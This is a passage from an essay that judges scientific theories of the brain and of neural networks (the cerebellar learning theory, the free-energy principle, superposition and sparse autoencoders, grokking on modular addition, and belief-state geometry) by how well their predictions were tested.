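Synapses that were silent when the error occurred do not change. The minus sign follows Albus, who expected active synapses to weaken, whereas Marr had expected them to strengthen.

*Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* notes that Marr and Albus built on what was already known about the wiring and electrical properties of the cerebellum. But the change they proposed in the synapses was a bold guess. They specified a new form of plasticity, including which synapses would change and what would trigger it, about a decade before Masao Ito and his colleagues found the weakening, called long-term depression, in the early 1980s. Few predictions of the dopamine theory were as specific so far in advance.

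Later support was mixed. *How do climbing fibers teach?* (Otis, Mathews and colleagues, 2012) reports that experiments have confirmed that climbing fibres can drive particular kinds of motor learning. But many researchers believe that several forms of plasticity contribute to the standard examples, such as learning to blink at a tone that predicts a puff of air. *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time* notes that biologists have found many other forms of plasticity in the cerebellum since the early 1980s, and that modellers have gradually extended the theory to include them. The review *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* judges that the theory has held up remarkably well "in broad strokes", but still has no concise answer to what the cerebellum does.

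By the five questions, the cerebellar theory's record is not obviously worse than the dopamine theory's. Both identified a teaching signal, are supported by experiments that manipulate that signal, and have needed additions. However, the TD equation gives a number for every moment of a trial, which researchers can compare with a spike count, while the cerebellar theory mainly predicted which synapses would change and when. Researchers can also state in one line what a dopamine neuron is supposed to compute, but they still disagree about what the cerebellum's learning is for. The line between a celebrated theory and a partly successful one is therefore blurred, and some of the difference is probably reputation.

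### The free-energy principle

The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, has a much wider scope than any of these theories. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, summarizes it as the claim that the brain seeks to minimize surprise, and notes that it claims to subsume efficient coding among other ideas. Surprise has an exact meaning here. Let o be what the senses register and s its hidden cause. The brain has a model that gives the probability p(o, s) of each combination, called a generative model, and a current belief q(s) about the cause. The free energy is

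F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)] = −ln p(o) + D,

where the sum runs over the possible causes. The term −ln p(o) is the surprise, and D is never negative and measures how far the belief is from the one that Bayes' rule prescribes.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle. Beforehand, it put the probability of a nearby predator at 0.2. Under its model, a rustle has probability 0.9 if a predator is nearby and 0.1 if not. The overall probability of a rustle is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the surprise is −ln 0.26, or 1.35. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a predator given the rustle is 0.18/0.26, or 0.69. If the animal believes the probability is 0.5, its free energy is 1.43. Changing that belief to 0.69 lowers the free energy to 1.35, the lowest value it can reach by changing its belief alone.

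If the belief can take any form, minimizing free energy is the same as Bayesian inference. Gershman concludes that the principle then makes the same predictions, for an animal that observes but does not act, as the general hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian. The principle needs further assumptions to make distinctive predictions. The best-known theory derived this way is predictive coding, in which feedback connections carry predictions and forward connections carry errors. To derive it, Friston and colleagues assumed a hierarchical model, beliefs that are bell-shaped and independent of one another, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and beliefs that update by small steps down its slope. If recordings contradicted predictive coding, a theorist could give up any one of these assumptions and keep the principle. Gershman does not think this flexibility is necessarily bad, provided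 that researchers can verify the assumptions in each application.

Dopamine is a good test of the free-energy principle because the principle's advocates have a theory of it. In 2012 Friston and colleagues proposed that dopamine signals precision, the reciprocal of variance, which represents the brain's confidence in a cue. They replaced reward with prior beliefs about which states the animal will occupy, so that rewards become familiar sensory states. Colombo and Wright object that many familiar states are not rewarding. They also argue that the theories of dopamine as pleasure and motivation, as incentive salience and as prediction error each explain something that this replacement would lose. They infer from the coexistence of these theories that no single theory will do, but the inference is weak because several partial theories would also be expected before someone finds the right one.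 Their narrower complaint, that advocates claimed the principle absorbs the other theories without showing the derivations, is better founded.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, agree that the principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement, but reply that critics are wrong to ask this of a principle. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball but lets a physicist calculate the path of a particular ball. Likewise, a researcher who commits to a specific generative model has a theory that can fail. The logic is correct, but in practice nobody can yet measure an animal's generative model separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain, as a physicist can weigh a ball before throwing it. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning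 and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the modelling choices that such theories require as "ultimately arbitrary".

Researchers are trying to make those choices testable. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) claim support for the principle from networks of living neurons grown outside the body. By Friston's own argument, such a result supports the model built for those networks but not the principle itself. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) cites attempts to distinguish active inference, the theory of behaviour that grew out of the principle, from rival theories of cognition. In a September 2026 review, *The phantastic organ*, Friston and Parr present predictive coding as a source of hypotheses about anatomy and physiology that experimenters can check. It would be unfair to call the principle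 a failure, but any evidence will support these narrower models rather than the principle. The same is true of efficient coding, though more of its models have passed their tests.

### What a new field could copy

Some features the three theories shared also appear in the comparison cases, so they are not signs of a good theory. The free-energy principle also borrowed its mathematics, from physics and machine learning. The Marr–Albus theory had a well-mapped circuit, a limited subject and a striking confirmed prediction, but it left the main question about the cerebellum open.

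The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between Hodgkin and Huxley's 1949 carrier theory and their 1952 equations. Both gave a realistic spike for the same axon, but only the 1952 equations took their constants from separate measurements. A new field can plan to make such measurements. *Computational neuroscience* judges a model by how much data it accounts for, how simple it is and whether it generalizes to new predictions. In 1949 the carrier theory would have looked promising on the first two criteria, so the list should also include where a model's constants come from.

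A field can also decide in advance which phenomena a theory covers and which measurement each of its terms corresponds to. It can look for a system where experimenters can hold the supposed cause fixed or change it, even if the system is as unrepresentative as a squid's axon. When a prediction fails, researchers can name the assumption they think is wrong and find another result that depends on it, as Hodgkin and Huxley did.

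Other traits are visible only in hindsight. In 1952 nobody could have known that the excess potassium exchange didn't mean the whole scheme was wrong, and might come partly from ions moving in single file. In 1961 Barlow had good reasons to choose Shannon's redundancy as his measure, and could not have known he would later want a different one. In 1993 Schultz and his colleagues took the neurons' silence before the juice as evidence against the kind of theory it later supported.

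## 2022 to 2026: superposition as a theory of what network activations represent

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Their job is easier than a physiologist's in one respect, because they can read or change any number inside the network and run the same input again. The hard part is knowing what the numbers mean. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and usually passes the sum through a function called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation.

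Some neurons in artificial networks respond to one recognizable thing, as Barlow's bug detectors seemed to, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Nobody can tell from the activity of such a neuron which of these things is in the input, so researchers can't describe a network by listing one thing that each neuron detects.

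### More features than dimensions

A layer of 512 neurons produces 512 activations for each piece of input, which define a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Many features seem to be directions in such a space. In 2013, for example, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took a network's vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and got a vector close to the one for "queen".

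At most 512 directions in this space can all be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, and that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Each neuron then lies partly along the directions of many features and responds to all of them. The features also interfere with one another, because an active feature makes every feature that is not quite perpendicular to it look slightly active too. Sparse features seldom interfere, because few are active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern form of the idea to work by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh on embeddings, the vectors that stand for words and other inputs.

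Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network simple enough to show when this happens. Its input is a list x of n made-up features, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that the network gives to feature i, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the average of

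Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on sparsity. When all the features were always active, it kept the two most important, at right angles, and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

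### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and a single number h to store them in. Suppose the features are equally important, each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

One option is to keep the first feature and drop the second, so that W = [1, 0]. The network recovers x₁ exactly. Its best guess for x₂ is always the mean, p/2, and the expected squared error is the variance of x₂:

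p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store the two with opposite signs, so that W = [1, −1] and h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs are then ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is right. If only x₂ is 0.8, h is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8, which is right again. Errors occur only when both are active. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two such random numbers averages 1/6. There are two errors of that size, and both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is

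p²/3.

Sharing has a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dropping a feature. At p = 0.01, the loss from dropping a feature is about a hundred times larger, because the loss from sharing shrinks with the square of p and the loss from dropping shrinks only in proportion to p.

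Without the ReLU, an active x₁ would produce −x₁ in the second output, so sharing a dimension would add error even when the two features were never active together. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

The result also depends on the second feature's importance, I. If errors on that feature count only I times as much as errors on the first, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6 when the features share the dimension and I(p/3 − p²/4) when the second is dropped. At p = 0.1 the two losses are equal when I is about 0.06. As I rises past that value, the best network switches abruptly from ignoring the second feature to giving it a full-length direction. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found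 roughly the regions the calculation predicts, in which the second feature is ignored, is in superposition, or has the dimension to itself. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved a version of this case without biases and found some smoother transitions, along with a fourth solution in which both features point the same way and the network confuses them.

### Pentagons and other arrangements

To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

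Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. Each of two opposite features has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. Each of three features at 120 degrees has 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or 2/3. In networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at particular fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a twisted cube called a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which asks how electrons that repel one another will settle on a sphere.

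Real features are unlikely to be identical or independent, and a network arranges unequal or correlated features differently. When one feature of a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and rearranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was not. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to networks that overfit a small data set.

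Groups at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results before the paper came out, though Redwood found that the boundaries between phases moved considerably with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but they were much less sure about the shapes, which in some ways seemed to them "too elegant to be true".

Superposition is also only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of four equally common features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next word, and one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits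 its prediction among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Mixing features in one neuron therefore lowers the loss even without superposition.

### From sparse coding to the sparse autoencoder

If a network's features are sparse and in superposition, finding them is the same problem that Olshausen and Field posed for photographs, which was to explain each input with a few elements from a large set. Four steps convert their objective into that of a sparse autoencoder.

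1. Replace the image patch with a vector x of a network's activations, and the basis functions φᵢ with feature directions fᵢ.
2. Use the absolute value as the penalty, one of the three that Olshausen and Field tried. The quantity to minimize is then |x − Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ|² + α Σᵢ |cᵢ|, where cᵢ is the amount of feature i and α sets the weight of the penalty.
3. Fix each direction at length 1. This replaces the adjustments that kept Olshausen and Field's patterns from escaping the penalty.
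4. Calculate the coefficients in a single pass, cᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ · x + bᵢ), where the weights mᵢ and the bias bᵢ are learned.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) minimized this loss, using the same vector for mᵢ and fᵢ. The main departure from the 1996 model is the fourth step, which removes the competition between similar cells that shaped the coefficients. This makes the autoencoder a cruder way to find a sparse code. Bricken and colleagues preferred it because it could handle 8 billion activation vectors and because a stronger method might find features that the network itself could not recover. An autoencoder is built much like one of the network's own layers, so it should have similar limits.

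Bricken and colleagues also worked at a larger scale, learning as many as 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons, compared with Olshausen and Field's 192 basis functions.

The absolute-value penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate every active feature. If a feature is present with strength a, the autoencoder chooses the coefficient c that minimizes (a − c)² + αc, which is c = a − α/2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed a design meant to avoid such problems. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes another solution, which is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients. It applied this method to a network trained on brain recordings, the kind of data sparse coding was first meant to explain.

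### Evidence from the dictionaries

The early results were encouraging. One feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the training text but 81 per cent of the text on which the feature was active, and no single neuron corresponded to the feature. Removing the feature's contribution made the network worse at predicting Arabic, and holding the feature at its highest value shifted the network's output to Arabic. These effects are better evidence than the feature's response to Arabic that the network uses the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, not on what the rest of the network did with them.

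Bricken and colleagues also trained a second network from a different random start. The typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other network, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

Cunningham and colleagues automatically scored features from two small language models. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples of text that activates it, then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In early layers, autoencoder features scored higher than neurons, principal components and independent components. By layer 4 they scored only about as well as independent components, and in the last layer they scored hardly better than any of the alternatives.

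Later tests cast doubt on what these scores measure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues compared trained language models with ones whose weights were random, and the features of both got similar scores. Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling their network's weights. In the shuffled network, many features responded to a single word, and the others made little sense to the researchers. The two findings are compatible if the automatic score favours simple features. In Cunningham and colleagues' sample, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55, while one for legal terms and court cases scored only 0.19.

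A random network has such features because text is already sparse, with one word out of tens of thousands at each position, and random weights give each word its own direction. Even before training, the network therefore has directions for more words than it has dimensions. So a high score does not show that training produced the features or that the network uses them.

Another difficulty is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. With a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 features they found three, one responding mainly to letters, one mainly to digits and one to strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more base64 features. They conjecture that the network has a definite set of fine-grained features, which small dictionaries combine into broader ones.

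Feature splitting may instead result from the penalty. Suppose that a network has one direction for "base64" and another, at right angles, for "digit", and that both are active with strength 1. Listing them separately adds 2α to the penalty. A single entry for "digit in base64", pointing between the two, needs a coefficient of only √2 and adds 1.41α. A dictionary with spare room will thus add entries for common combinations even if the network represents only their components. Observing feature splitting is therefore not enough to show which explanation is right.

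Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that starting the same autoencoder from different random weights also changes the features it learns. In one dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent recurred from one run to the next. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. This is the most damaging result for the method, because nobody can check an autoencoder's features against the true ones in a real network.

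Practical tests have gone badly as well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those used in training. Linear probes are weighted sums fitted directly to a network's activations. The team reported the result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* and gave research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*, also from 2025, reports that simple baselines matched autoencoders even at jobs that seemed to suit autoencoders, such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers still thought an ambitious version of the method was worth pursuing, but distinguished this from believing that "SAEs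 in their current form are great".

These failures count against sparse autoencoders more than against superposition. A layer could hold thousands of features in superposition and the method could still recover the wrong ones. Linear probes also succeed, as one would expect if features are directions. But if autoencoders can recover the wrong features, their successes are also weaker evidence for superposition. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats autoencoder results as direct evidence for it, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that it is still a hypothesis for large language models, since dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. The second view is right. The researcher chooses how many entries the dictionary has, so having more entries than the layer has dimensions is not evidence of superposition.

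Even when someone has identified the right features, interference between overlapping directions makes the weights seem to connect unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these spurious connections as a central obstacle to explaining how a network works in general, rather than how it handled one example.

### Features that form curves

Elhage and colleagues assumed that each feature has one direction and varies only in strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025), Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and colleagues found exceptions. Some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order, and do the same for the months. Other researchers have reported that language models place whole numbers along a helix. A network can use such a shape to calculate, for example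 by turning three sevenths of the way around the circle to move three days forward.

The toy model does not explain why the days of the week appear in order around a circle, even though the seven points look a lot like seven features in superposition. If the days were interchangeable features, any order would have the same loss. Tuesday sits next to Monday because of how the days are related, so the theory has to account for those relations. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies how correlations between features shape their arrangement, and offers a way to tell a pattern of separate features from a continuous curve. Some networks also arrange their activations according to probabilities over hidden states, as a different theory predicted.

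A defender can save the linear hypothesis by describing the features differently. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and linear probes could not identify which squares held black or white pieces. Neel Nanda and colleagues then used linear probes to identify whether each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these worked well. This was a real discovery about the network, but it also shows how much freedom the hypothesis allows. As Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

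### Superposition and scaling laws

The most quantitative test so far uses a pattern from outside interpretability research. As language models get larger, their loss (the average error in predicting the next word) falls as a power of their size. Liu, Liu and Gore tried to derive this pattern from superposition in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025).

They used Elhage and colleagues' toy model and made some features more common than others, with the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to 1/i^α. They also varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Strong decay produced weak superposition, in which the network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions. The loss then comes from the features the network does not represent. For α above 1, it falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. If α is 1.2, doubling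 m reduces the loss by only 13 per cent.

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between two directions in a space of m dimensions is typically about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. In the toy networks, this held over a wide range of α. When feature frequencies fell off steeply, the loss shrank faster, following a rule that Liu and colleagues observed but did not derive.

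To compare this with real models, they treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared overlap between the output directions of different tokens fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the loss as

L = C/m^a + constant,

and found an exponent a of 0.91 ± 0.04. From published figures for the Chinchilla models they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

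Using tokens as features is clever because anyone can count tokens and measure their frequencies, which is impossible for the features inside a network. But it also narrows the test. A model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions cannot give each token a perpendicular direction, so some overlap in its output layer is unavoidable and is little evidence about the layers in between. The overlaps also don't show that training arranged the directions, because random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m.

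The exponent is harder to explain away, but it is a weaker match than it looks. Both estimates are below 1 by about twice their error margins. Each fit also includes a constant that depends on the model family and the test data. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, under different conditions. Liu and colleagues note that part of the loss must depend on the number of layers, which their theory does not cover. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly made models deeper instead of wider.

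### The five questions

The toy model assumes sparse features, fewer dimensions than features and a ReLU, and it produces both clean and polysemantic neurons, as real networks do. It produces more polysemantic neurons where features are rarer, which would explain why such neurons become more common in the later layers of Inception v1. It can also compute in superposition. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could do it for only 20 features, but the toy network did it approximately for more. As superposition formed, networks became over three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. This is a good range of results for so small a model, though most of the links to real networks are qualitative.

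Theorists have mostly not used independent data to fix the toy model's parameters, though token frequencies are the exception. The model's behaviour depends on how common and how important each feature is, and Elhage and colleagues listed estimating both in real networks as an open problem. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, if few enough features are active at once, a layer can in principle hold exponentially many features and still let the next layer read them. This removes an objection to the superposition hypothesis but doesn't show that any network stores features this way.

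The observations that Elhage and colleagues cited in support of the theory, such as the trend in Inception v1, were already known. They also made riskier predictions. They suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples should be easier to interpret, and that mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their neurons for each input, should have less superposition. Liu and colleagues proposed that encouraging superposition would let small models perform as well as larger ones. These are proper predictions, and the failure of any of them would be informative. The theory's most exact results are the geometric shapes, but Elhage and colleagues were least willing to predict those for real networks.

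Interventions on toy networks support the theory, since changing the sparsity or the weight decay creates or removes superposition as expected. In language models, the experiments with the Arabic feature show that changing the activations along one direction has specific effects. They don't show that there are more such directions than dimensions, which is the claim that distinguishes superposition. Only one intervention has targeted that claim. Bricken and colleagues tried to train superposition away, but the polysemantic neurons remained.

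Finding fewer features than dimensions in a layer would refute superposition there, but nobody knows how to count features. Elhage and colleagues had in mind a working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. Efficient coding had a similar gap until Field measured the spectrum of natural scenes. Token counts fill this gap for a language model's output layer, but it is hard to see what could fill it for the intermediate layers.

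## 2023 to 2026: theories that predict what a network will learn

The toy model of superposition takes a list of features that a researcher has chosen and predicts how a network will store them. Other theories are meant to derive the features themselves from the task or the training data. The clearest success is on a task small enough for researchers to work out the whole answer.

### Addition on a clock

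Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 makes 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right by memorizing them, but it failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums climbed to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

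Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

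Finally it gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is right and less otherwise.

On a clock with 7 hours, take 5 + 4. With k = 1, 5 sits at 257 degrees and 4 at 206. Together they make 463 degrees, or 103 after a full turn, which is where 2 sits. The scores are:

| Candidate answer | 2 | 1 or 3 | 0 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
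| Score with k = 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Sum | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer, and with two it scores 1.60 higher. On the clock with 113 hours, any single frequency leaves some wrong answer scoring within 0.002 of the right one, so the network needs several. It used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

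The evidence for this account is unusually complete. The cosine identity requires two products with equal and opposite weights, and for k = 14 the measured weights were 44.6 and −43.6. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the loss on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, and removing the other 95 per cent slightly improved its performance.

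Knowing the mechanism also let them measure how the network changed before its accuracy jumped. They tracked the loss with only the key frequencies kept and the loss with only those frequencies removed, and both changed smoothly before the jump. The network first memorized answers, then gradually built the circular mechanism. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

### Deriving the circles

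Nanda and colleagues found this mechanism by examining a network, not by predicting it. Later work showed which parts of it recur. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers learned far fewer frequencies than simple networks without attention, the component that moves information between positions in the input. The simple networks used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock. Changing the training settings could also produce a different mechanism, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can add without the trigonometric identities. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that image-generating networks used the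 identities, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical groups.

Modular multiplication seemed to be an exception, because networks trained on it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers' using the wrong measuring tool. On a 7-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, they can be multiplied by adding their exponents. The sum is 9, which is 3 on a 6-hour clock, and 3³ is 6. Multiplying directly gives 20, which is also 6 on the 7-hour clock. When the analysis uses exponents, the frequencies become few and clean again, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. This is a modest case of unification, because one pattern of derivation covers two tasks that had seemed to need separate ones. It also shows that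 a mechanism can look messy only because it has been described in the wrong terms.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explained why the circles appear at all. A network's margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the best wrong one, on the input where that gap is smallest. They proved that in simplified networks, maximizing the margin is enough to fix the learned features completely, and that for modular addition these features are the sines and cosines. The 7-hour clock gives a rough idea of why more frequencies help. If a network divides a total weight of 1 equally among its frequencies, the right answer leads by 0.38 with one, 0.80 with two and 1.17 with all three. (The theorem limits the size of the network's weights, not of its scores, so this is only an illustration.)

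The derivation starts from a goal, as efficient coding does, and has no constants to fit. But it accounts for a mechanism that was already known, and it does not explain why transformers learn only a handful of frequencies. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), which also analyzes a simplified network, predicts that the network will learn the frequencies one at a time, starting with those that are strongest in the way the numbers are encoded.

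### Shapes that the data fix in advance

A second theory does make its prediction before anyone trains the network. It applies to data from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit.

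Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. Suppose the first digit is 0. The machine emits a 0 every time at the first position and half the time at the random one, so the first is twice as likely. The reader now believes with probability 2/3 that a 1 comes next, and with probability 1/3 that the pattern is about to restart. If the next digit is 1, only the first possibility survives, and the reader knows that a random digit follows. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances that the machine emits symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, the new belief is

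η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾ · 1),

where multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to one.

If the machine has three hidden states, every belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The points a reader can reach form a shape that anyone who knows the machine can calculate. A network that predicts the machine's output as well as possible has to keep track of the same information, so Shai and colleagues expected to find this shape in its activations.

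The beliefs contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. Before reading anything, after reading 10 and after reading 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After 01, however, the digit following that one is certain to be 0, while in the other two cases it is not certain. A network trained only to predict the next symbol should still distinguish the three cases, because it will need that information to make its prediction one step later.

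For their main test, Shai and colleagues chose a process called Mess3, whose reachable beliefs form a fractal. They trained a small transformer on its output, then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final activations to the three probabilities that make up a belief. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. A linear map from 64 dimensions might do this by chance, so they fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and found that it also worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

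In Mess3 the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities carry the same information, so this test cannot show which of them the network represents. Another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, has 36 beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). But the shape formed by the beliefs appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers.

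Very few results in interpretability come as close as this one to the standard of the 1952 spike calculation. The shape is intricate, it comes from the data rather than the network, and only the linear map is fitted. The theory does not require the map to be linear, though. A hand-built transformer solves the two-random-bits process without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linearity found in trained networks still needs an explanation. The 2024 experiments also did not show that the network uses the beliefs.

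### Belief states in language models

In September 2026, Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested the theory on ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters, generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had not been trained on these processes and had to infer them from the prompt. Their predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. In the best layer, linear maps recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

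Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the activations, which the 2024 work had not done. When they overwrote the relevant part with values that fitted the belief, the predictions stayed about as good as before, but when they substituted an unrelated belief, the predictions became much worse. This is good evidence that the models use the representation. But the team had selected processes on which the models predicted well. One of the larger models, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters, and on 10 of the 40 processes the smallest model did no better than a rule based on the last letter alone. The prompts were also strings of letters, not language.

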